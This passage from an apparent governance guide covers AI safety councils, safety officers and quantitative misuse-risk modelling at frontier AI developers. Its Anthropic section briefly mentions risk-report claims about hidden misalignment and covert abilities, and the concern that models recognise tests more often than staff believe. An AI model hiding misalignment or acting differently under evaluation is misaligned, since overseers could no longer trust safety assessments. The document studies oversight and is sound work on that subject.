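Under a single-member veto, a flawed model gets through only if all five members miss the flaw. Each has a 40% chance of missing it, so all five miss it about 1% of the time (0.4 to the fifth power), and the veto stops about 99% of flawed models. Each member has a 90% chance of not objecting to a sound model, so nobody objects 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), and the veto also stops 41% of sound models. Under a majority rule, at least three members have to object to stop a release. The chances of exactly three, four and five objections to a flawed model are about 34.6%,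 25.9% and 7.8%, so a majority rule stops about 68% of flawed models. By the same calculation, it stops about 1% of sound models.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Bad releases stopped | Good releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One (single-member veto) | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three (majority) | 68% | 1% |

The best rule depends on how common fatal flaws are and how much is lost by stopping a good model. Suppose 5 of every 100 proposed releases have a fatal flaw. A majority rule would let through between one and two of them and stop about one good release. A veto would let through almost none but stop about 39 good ones. That could still be worthwhile for a model that might help someone cause a disaster, if stopping means a fortnight of extra tests. But if it means cancelling the model, management will soon abolish the veto. Requiring two objections is an attractive compromise.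 Alternatively, one objection could trigger a short delay and three a full stop.

These calculations fail if all five members rely on the same management briefing. Suppose the briefing includes the flaw 75% of the time, and each member who reads about the flaw recognises it with probability 0.8. Each member still catches 60% of flaws overall, since 0.75 times 0.8 is 0.6. But when the briefing omits the flaw, all five miss it. The veto therefore stops only 75% of bad releases instead of 99%, and adding more members who read the same briefing would not help. The majority rule stops 71%, so the choice of rule hardly matters any more. False alarms also cluster, because one misleading paragraph can make all five members object to a sound model.

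Real councils face the problem of members relying on the same briefing. When OpenAI strengthened its safety committee in 2024, it had company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. A council's founder can reduce this problem by giving members different sources. For example, one member could read the raw test results, another could interview the testers, and a third could hear from the third-party watchdog without management in the room. Members should also write down their views before discussing them, because the most confident speaker may otherwise sway the rest.

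The charter also has to specify what happens if the council reaches no decision. A missed quorum delays a release if the council must approve it, but lets the release through if it goes ahead unless the council objects. The second rule gives management a reason to schedule votes when members are likely to be on holiday. Requiring approval is safer for a company's most capable models. The council also needs the power to call its own emergency meetings.

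### What the council publishes

The council can safely publish its charter, its members' names and outside interests, and an annual count of the releases it reviewed, delayed and refused. For each major release, it could also publish its recommendation and say whether management followed it, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If the council published nothing, the public would have to trust it blindly, but publishing everything could reveal a model's dangerous abilities or make members afraid to speak frankly.

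Without the annual count, outsiders cannot tell whether a council has never needed to use its powers or is afraid to use them.

### What companies have now

OpenAI has the most fully documented arrangement, with one internal group and one committee of directors. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the two reports described above. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. Company leaders make the final decision, so the group cannot stop a release. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. That guidance is sensible for an adviser but would be odd for a body meant to slow or stop releases.

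The Safety and Security Committee has more power. According to Fortune (2024), chief executive Sam Altman left it in September 2024, when it also gained authority to delay launches until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Quartz reported that it would exercise this oversight alongside the full board. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, described the power more modestly in an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* (2025), saying the committee could "request delays" until certain safeguards were in place. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release.

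The committee therefore has the formal power to delay a release, but no public record shows it doing so. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay reliably within its authorised tasks. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision without saying whether the committee had any part in it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A founder writing a charter should use "must" instead of "may" so that both the review and the oversight are mandatory.

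OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote separately to meet its legal duties, forbids deployment when the residual risk is above an acceptable level. The rule is useful, but whoever judges the residual risk may be under pressure to launch. The roles may also change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

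The councils at other companies are mostly advisory or have a different job:

| Body | What it does | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Recommends whether a model's development or deployment should proceed, and on what conditions | No, it makes recommendations |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Works with the other council on extreme risks from future systems | Unclear, but its described role is protective and advisory |
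| Microsoft's Aether Committee | Advises company leaders on AI | No |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram | No, its decisions concern posts rather than models |

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has a governance board for its frontier models, though it is unclear whether the board can stop a release by itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds, the ability levels that require stronger safeguards. xAI's policy relies more than most on numerical benchmarks. Companies can use thresholds to determine when they have to make a decision, but thresholds don't give anyone the authority to say no. Anthropic gives much of that authority to one executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, instead of a council.

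### Do councils blur responsibility and slow the work?

Critics of councils argue that when seven people approve a release, none of them feels responsible for it, because the research lead can cite the council's approval while the council can say it relied on the research lead. Critics also say that a council takes time and that much of its work repeats what risk staff and auditors already do. Schuett and colleagues agree that most ethics boards support or duplicate existing work, which makes a company less efficient, but they think an extra safety net is justified when the stakes are high.

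The worry about responsibility is more serious, but good drafting can deal with much of it. The executive who owns the risk should sign the request for release and remain accountable for the result. Each council member should record a vote and the reason for it. If leaders go ahead against the council's advice, one named person should sign that decision too. Investigators would then know whom to question after an accident, which they would not know at many companies without a council.

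Safety reviews delay releases, and OpenAI acknowledged in November 2026 that its new safety requirements slow its own. Some delay is the purpose of a review, but unnecessary delay usually comes from involving the council only at the end. Members who follow the tests during training can decide within days of the final results. A deadline for the decision also helps, provided it is counted only from the day the council has received every document on its list.

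## The AI safety officer

The best-documented example of an AI safety officer is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic created the post in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists six duties for the officer. The officer proposes updates to the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and checks major contracts against the policy. The officer also handles reports of non-compliance, makes judgment calls about what the policy means, and oversees how the company carries it out, including whether the work has enough resources. The list is not meant to be complete, and it omits incident response, which the officer is a natural person to lead.

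### From the policy to the board

The officer's first task is to keep the policy current. Anthropic had issued nine versions by July 2026, five of them since February. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects some of the directors. The obvious weakness is that the officer helps write the policy's thresholds and also judges whether the company has reached them. The board should therefore ask whether any model is close to a threshold before it agrees to move that threshold.

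Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much judgment is involved. One way to meet it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the overall gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 times 9, or 81. Version 3.4 narrowed the threshold so that a steady overall pace no longer counts, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may continue as it is, while the threshold is meant to catch a runaway one. That is reasonable, but the board should still hear the argument from someone other than the people proposing the change.

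The officer then collects the evidence. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Colleagues look for gaps in the draft, and the approvers receive their comments along with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on misalignment on several claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than staff believe. An officer with limited time should start with these possible failures. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which may catch errors but can't replace an independent check.

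Anthropic's chief executive and its safety officer then approve each Risk Report together, deciding whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment plans can proceed. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the trust. The board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a company's models add little to the danger that other developers' models already create.

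Because a Risk Report does not accompany every release, the officer also needs to sign off on individual models. A useful approval names the exact version, the safeguards and the intended users, so that nobody can apply it to a later model. Approval matters most for internal use, because Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and staff could be using the model throughout that time.

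If something goes wrong after approval, the officer should be able to restrict access before staff agree on the cause. Staff need to save the logs before routine deletion, and one named person should decide when normal service resumes. The officer also has to track legal deadlines, such as the 72 hours Illinois allows for reporting a serious incident. But if the officer approved the release, someone else, preferably internal audit, should investigate whether that approval was a mistake.

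The safety officer reports to the board. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. A committee like this needs to know which releases the officer refused, which conditions are overdue, and what staff or time management declined to provide. It should hear some of this without the chief executive in the room.

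### How staff report a breach

Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, and the options must include the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member.

The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, document its findings and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update that includes reports the company could not substantiate. This is a good rule because several unproven complaints about the same team may reveal a problem that no single complaint could prove. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may choose to tell the public.

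The details are in a separate non-compliance policy. AIWI found that an earlier version used the outside reporting service NAVEX for anonymous reports and appeared to let research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models use the channel. The policy covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, so staff have to report other misconduct elsewhere. In March 2026, Anthropic posted an update that added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could help, for example, a junior engineer who notices a skipped test but doesn't know whether it was required.

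The scaling policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the Risk Reports with the officer. An executive outside the officer's team may still answer to the chief executive, so a company copying this system should send complaints about either approver straight to the board.

### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Until Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, its safety officer could cite a rule to refuse a release. The company had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards were late, the model would presumably have to wait. The earlier version also promised prompt action to reduce the risk to an acceptable level if the company could not introduce the required safeguards immediately.

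The rule was never absolute. From the second version of the policy onwards, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*).

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic's argument was that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Two commitments to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

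- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

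Neither commitment covers the more likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. The officer can still refuse to approve a release, and version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. But the officer now has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise, whereas before it might have been enough to show that the policy required it.

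The policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, but it names both as approvers, so the natural reading is that either can block. The officer can also press for a vote of the board and the trust by arguing that the case for release depends on marginal risk, and can trigger an outside review by judging a report on a highly capable model to be significantly redacted.

Events in November 2026 tested these definitions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the automated-research threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic published a safety document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it. According to Zinner's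 *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

As Zinner notes, both statements can be true. But they leave it unclear whether any existing model counts as "highly capable", and the remaining commitments to delay depend on that term. Deciding what it means is one of the officer's six duties. Even if a model clearly qualified, this would not necessarily lead to a delay, because with strong competitors Anthropic would struggle to show that nobody else was close. The more certain consequences are its plans for stronger security, fuller logging of its AI development and outside review of its Risk Reports.

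Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. However, they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. They suggest requiring board approval for any model above a certain capability level.

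Other commentators are harsher about Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi values the power of the chief science officer, chief executive, board and trust to veto major advances, but calls the policy as a whole "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". In October, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the loss of the unilateral commitment to stop among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that chief executive Dario Amodei replied by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to the Mythos model.

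The critics are right that the officer's position is weaker. A chief executive will find it easier to dismiss an objection raised two days before a launch than a rule accepted when no launch was near. But the November announcement gives some support to the argument about honesty. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold even though it was about to sell shares to the public and had good reason to keep quiet.

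### Who holds these posts

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer of Anthropic, became its Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. He replaced Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who held the post for roughly the policy's first year while also chief technology officer. Kaplan was presumably still in the post when version 3.0 of the policy appeared, since the people with a veto included the chief science officer. Version 3.4 does not name the officer or specify whom the officer reports to. In November 2026, McCandlish wrote that he leads much of Anthropic's safety work, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He did not describe himself as the officer, so it is unclear whether the post has changed hands; a company should at least publish the name of the person who holds it.

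OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its head of preparedness, who leads the testing of models for severe risks and the development of safeguards. The post carries less formal power than Anthropic's, because the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation and company leaders decide. It has changed hands often. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held it from October 2023 until July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and left the role by about April 2025. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares, and in February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The advertisement listed the post in the safety systems team, which suggests that its holder does not report directly to the chief executive.

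Neither of the first two heads stayed a year. Someone who leaves that soon may never follow a risk from the first warning to the finished safeguard, and will struggle to build the standing needed to refuse a release.

Other developers divide the job differently. Google DeepMind relies on its councils. In its 2025 risk framework, xAI planned to have separate "risk owners" for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control, which would put the responsibility in the first line of defense. Microsoft has had a chief responsible AI officer since 2019, whose job covers much more than frontier risks.

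### What a protected post looks like in a bank

A bank's chief risk officer has a similar problem, because the bank earns money by taking the risks the officer is supposed to question. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, recommended protections for the post in its 2015 corporate governance principles. It said the risk officer should have no responsibility for any business that earns revenue and should not also be the finance chief, operating chief or head of audit. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment, dismissal, pay and budget. If the bank removes the officer, it should announce the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its regulator.

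American rules for large banks require the chief risk officer to report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer's pay must also be consistent with taking an objective view of the bank's risks.

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's head of preparedness | Chief risk officer at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role in a risky decision | Approves with the chief executive | Leads testing and safeguards, while others decide | Challenges the business; veto powers vary |
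| Other posts | Permitted, and held by both known officers | None in the 2025 advertisement | No revenue-earning or other top post |
| Reports to | Not set in the policy | Safety systems team, as advertised | Chief executive and the board's risk committee |
| Protection from dismissal | None in the policy | None in the Preparedness Framework | Board approval and public disclosure |

Some evidence suggests that these protections matter. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that American banks whose risk officer reported to the board instead of the chief executive did better in the 2007–2008 crisis. This is a correlation, and cautious banks may be more likely to choose that arrangement. Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 is also suggestive. The bank had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, although its problems had begun earlier.

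### Choices in designing the post

An officer who reports only to the chief executive hears about plans early and can get things done quickly, but may hesitate to contradict the person who sets their pay. Reporting only to the board makes it easier to object, but the officer may learn of a launch too late to influence it. Reporting to both, as in banks, is better than either, provided the officer can contact directors without asking permission.

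There is a good case for combining the post with a research job. A chief scientist understands the models, researchers will take their objections seriously, and a small developer may have nobody else qualified. But the scientist has to judge work they directed, and will have little time for safety in the weeks before a launch, when the officer is busiest. The EU code forbids this combination for the executive who monitors risk, although Anthropic could name someone other than its Responsible Scaling Officer for that role. A large developer should make the post full-time and recruit someone with research experience.

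If management can dismiss the officer, it can more easily replace a poor one, but also a good one who has just refused a release. Requiring a board vote for dismissal solves most of this problem, since directors can still remove an incompetent officer. The charter should also name a deputy who takes over as soon as the post is vacant, so that management cannot avoid oversight by leaving it empty.

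Pay is harder to fix. A company can easily exclude launch dates and revenue from the officer's bonus, but owning shares still gives the officer a financial reason to approve releases. If an officer owns $20 million of stock and delaying a release would lower the share price by 5%, the delay would cost the officer $1 million. At Anthropic, which expects a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a co-founder serving as officer presumably has far more at stake. Paying a hired officer a higher salary and granting few or no shares would reduce the conflict. A founder could place shares in a trust that sells them on a fixed schedule, though the share price would still matter to the founder until the last sale.

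### When the chief executive overrules the officer

A hypothetical company is about to release a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Its policy requires the model's filters to withstand 40 hours of attack by each of ten expert teams. Two teams get through, one after 9 hours and the other after 14. Engineers need three weeks to repair the filters. On Tuesday the safety officer refuses to approve the release, which is due on Friday. On Wednesday the chief executive overrules the officer, arguing that a competitor has already released a similar model with weaker filters.

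| When | What the company must record | Who must know |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | The officer's refusal, with the model version, the failed test and the repair that would change the answer | The chief executive, the research lead and the safety council |
| Wednesday | The chief executive's signed decision, with reasons and the residual risk accepted | The officer, the council, the full board and internal audit |
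| Thursday | The board's vote and each director's reasons | The chief executive, the officer and the staff who control the release |
| Friday, if the release goes ahead | The version released, any temporary restrictions and who will monitor them | The incident team and the outside auditor |
| Three weeks later | Whether the repair worked and whether anyone got through the filters | The board and the council |

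The officer's refusal has to reach the directors in full. A chief executive summarizing it might accurately report that eight of ten teams failed to break the filters, but omit that the policy required all ten to fail. The directors should also ask why the release cannot wait three weeks. The release may add little danger if the competitor's model already gives attackers what they need, but the directors would need evidence that it does.

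The release may comply with the company's published policy if that policy gives the chief executive the final decision, but it breaks the policy if the officer's approval or a passed test is required. California law can then penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework. The company also must not tell customers that the model passed its safety review. An officer who believes the company is breaking the law should be free to tell the authorities without asking the chief executive.

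At Anthropic, the chief executive could not properly settle this case alone. The argument about the competitor is a marginal-risk argument, and if it plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. Replacing directors so that they can replace the chief executive would take far longer than the three days between the refusal and the launch, so the officer's best protection is a rule that blocks the release until the board has voted.

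## The systemic-risk quantitative analyst

The systemic-risk quantitative analyst estimates how much harm a model is likely to add, so that the safety council can compare the estimate with the risk the company has agreed to accept. Test scores alone don't measure this. A model that solves hard hacking puzzles is a source of risk, but the harm also depends on who uses it, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop with 22 experts, also distinguishes sources of risk from the harm that results.

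The analyst defines the harm, maps the steps that lead to it, estimates each step, combines the estimates and compares the result with the company's risk tolerance. After release, the analyst updates the estimate. In a hypothetical example, a company is about to release a model with some skill at hacking, and its council wants to know how much the model would increase losses from ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

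### Defining the harm and drawing the chain

A useful definition of harm has a unit, a period and a point of comparison. Dollars a year work well for cybercrime, while deaths would be a better unit for biological weapons. The point of comparison is usually a world without the model. The added harm can look small if competitors' models would enable much of it anyway, so the analyst should report the figure both with and without this marginal-risk adjustment.

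In the example, before the model exists, criminals attack a group of large companies 50 times a year. They succeed 2% of the time, and each success costs the victim $40 million. That makes an average of one success and $40 million in losses a year.

The analyst can break the 2% into steps with an event tree. This diagram starts with a triggering event, such as a criminal choosing a victim, and branches at each later step according to whether that step succeeds. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. According to Jackson and colleagues, the first large-scale use of both methods was a 1975 American study of the chance of a nuclear reactor disaster.

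Suppose a criminal has a 40% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of reaching the important systems, then a 25% chance of locking the files before anyone notices, and then a 40% chance that the victim's backups fail. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the analyst can multiply them to get an overall chance of 2%. If an AI model raises the chance of breaking in from 40% to 60%, the overall chance rises to 3%. If it instead doubles the chance of success at two of the steps, the overall chance rises fourfold, to 8%. Someone who tested each skill separately could easily miss this combined effect.

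Event trees suit reactors better than AI. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so an event tree for AI will leave out some routes to harm. The analyst should keep a list of the known omissions, because leaving a route out has the same effect on the final figure as giving it zero risk.

### Estimating each step

A key risk indicator is a measurement, such as a score on a set of hacking tasks, that the analyst uses to adjust an estimate in the risk model. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used two such sets: Cybench, with 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. They wanted indicators that the best models had not yet mastered, since a test that every new model passes can't show whether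 the danger is still growing.

Indicators quickly become outdated. By July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues had rejected Cybench in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) because models were solving about 93% of it. Someone also has to judge what solving a puzzle implies about a real attack on a defended network.

Incident records describe real harm but are incomplete, because criminals rarely publicise their failures and many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in reported cybercrime losses in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The two figures cover different things, and the larger one includes spending on defence, but an analyst who relied on reported losses alone would start with far too low an estimate.

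Most incident records also make it hard to tell whether the attacker used AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic, 2026) helps fill this gap by matching real AI-enabled attacks to the steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The results suggest that an attacker's technical sophistication may not be a good guide to the danger. The analyst can use data like this to see where criminals already find AI useful, though a developer presumably sees misuse of its own models best.

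When tests and records don't provide enough evidence, the analyst has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this that tries to limit the influence of the most outspoken participant. In the version Murray and colleagues used, each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately estimate again.

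Collecting expert estimates is slow. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A single attack scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. An analyst should therefore read the experts' reasons as well as their numbers.

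### Combining the estimates

Suppose half of the criminals in the example use the new model, and it multiplies their chance of success by 1.5. Of the 50 attacks, 25 still have a 2% chance of success and 25 now have a 3% chance. Expected successes rise from 1 to 1.25 a year, and expected losses rise by $10 million a year, from $40 million to $50 million.

The company then adds safeguards that block 80% of the assisted criminals, who continue attacking without the model's help. Only five assisted attacks a year remain. Each has an extra 1% chance of causing a $40 million loss, so the expected added loss falls to $2 million a year. This is below the company's risk tolerance of $5 million, so on these figures the council can approve the release.

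With these safeguards in place, the added loss is:

*5 assisted attacks × 2% × (multiplier − 1) × $40 million = $4 million × (multiplier − 1)*

If the multiplier is 4 instead of 1.5, the added loss is $12 million, well over the $5 million tolerance. The break-even multiplier is 2.25, since $4 million times 1.25 is $5 million.

The multiplier is also the number the council knows least about. Past records give some idea of how often criminals attack, how often they succeed and what a success costs. The company can test its safeguards by hiring people to attack them. But the multiplier describes how much better criminals will perform with a tool they have not yet used. The number of attacks would have to rise from 50 to 125 a year to exceed the tolerance on its own, and the company would probably notice an error that large. It would be much harder to notice that the multiplier was 2.5 instead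 of 1.5.

The table shows the added loss for different multipliers and safeguards, in millions of dollars a year.

| Share of assisted criminals blocked | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 2.25 | Multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 12.5 | 30 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| 95% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3 |

The council could therefore seek stronger safeguards instead of arguing about the multiplier. If the company could block about 92% of assisted criminals, the release would stay within the tolerance even at a multiplier of 4, and improving the safeguards may well be quicker than improving the estimate.

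A table is enough when only one number is uncertain, but when many are, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The analyst can then report the average loss and the share of runs in which the loss exceeds the tolerance.

The simulation can still mislead if the computer picks each value independently. An AI model that is unusually good at breaking into networks is probably also good at moving through them, so the true values tend to be high together or low together. Jackson and colleagues note that five inputs have 10 pairs that might be linked, and ten inputs have 45. Most current risk models treat all inputs as independent. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by taking all the values for a run from the same expert, which keeps a pessimist's answers together.

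Simulation also can't reveal an effect the analyst left out. The calculation above assumes the model makes attacks more successful but not more frequent. If the five remaining assisted attacks became ten because AI saves criminals time, the added loss at a multiplier of 1.5 would be $8 million instead of $2 million, and the release would fail.

### Setting the risk tolerance

Setting the limit at $5 million is a judgement about how much harm to other people is acceptable in return for the model's benefits, and no calculation can show that the figure is right. The board should therefore set the limit, and do so before anyone has seen the test results.

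Other industries have made such judgements in public. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation regulator's requirement that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI companies have no equivalent. The nearest figure in American law is the threshold California and New York use to define a catastrophic risk, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but neither state specifies how likely such an event is allowed to be.

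AI companies mostly set capability thresholds instead, such as the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. These are easier to test, but they don't show how much more dangerous a model has become when it crosses one, so the council can't tell whether the planned safeguards are enough. A company can combine the two approaches by working backwards from its tolerance. In the example, the analyst would ask experts which test score suggests a multiplier of 2.25, and the company would set its capability threshold somewhat below that score.

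The company also has to specify which statistic the tolerance applies to. Suppose five experts estimate the multiplier. One thinks the model is no help and answers 1, two answer 1.5, and two answer 4. The median answer gives an added loss of $2 million, well within the tolerance, but the average of the five losses is $5.6 million, which exceeds it. If the company blocked 83% of assisted criminals instead of 80%, the average would drop just below $5 million, although two experts would still expect a loss of about $10 million. A company that chooses its statistic after seeing these figures will be tempted to choose the one that permits the launch.

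Average losses also don't show how severe a single event could be. Here, an added $2 million a year means about one extra successful attack every 20 years, costing $40 million. A society can't absorb a pandemic, however rare, in the same way it can absorb that loss, so a tolerance for biological risk should limit the chance of the disaster as well as the average loss. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the severity would appear to be infinite. Multiplying probability by severity is then useless, and the company needs a direct limit on the probability.

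The board needs a limit for the whole company as well as a tolerance for each model. Ten models that each add $4 million a year would all pass individually, but together they add $40 million.

### Updating after release

In the example, the company would need to count successful attacks for decades after releasing the model to tell whether the multiplier is 1.5 or 4. With the safeguards in place, the group of companies should suffer 1.05 successful attacks a year if the multiplier is 1.5, and 1.3 if it is 4. Random variation from year to year is much larger than that difference.

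The analyst should instead watch the inputs. The company can track how many malicious users get past its safeguards, whether new tools built on the model make it more capable, and what criminals tell each other about its usefulness. The scenario may also go out of date. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to steal and lock its victims' data but increasingly only steals it. An event tree that ends with locked files would miss those attacks.

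Some researchers make updating easier with a Bayesian network, which maps which factors influence which others and attaches probabilities. New evidence about one factor then changes the estimates for the rest. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using these networks to tie thresholds to measurable probabilities. According to Jackson and colleagues, standard Bayesian networks can't directly represent feedback, such as defenders improving because attackers have, and they need many more estimates as they grow.

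### How uncertain measured uplift is

Researchers call the help a model gives an attacker "uplift". The most direct way to measure it is to give some people the model and compare them with people who don't have it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

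The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Because only nine people finished, two more successes in the AI group would have moved the ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

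Hong and colleagues then pooled evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main one. But the AI group had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

The trial also gives reason for caution about expert judgement. In a related survey, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI did not appear.

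This result does not show that AI is safe in this area. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable. Many participants also used them poorly; 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

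The figures apply to novices in a laboratory, so the analyst can't apply them to the criminals in the ransomware example. For hacking, an analyst could start with *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a separate uplift study from the research organisation RAND. But the laboratory study involved 153 people over eight weeks and still produced a wide interval, so a council should not expect a precise multiplier in time for a launch.

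### The published models

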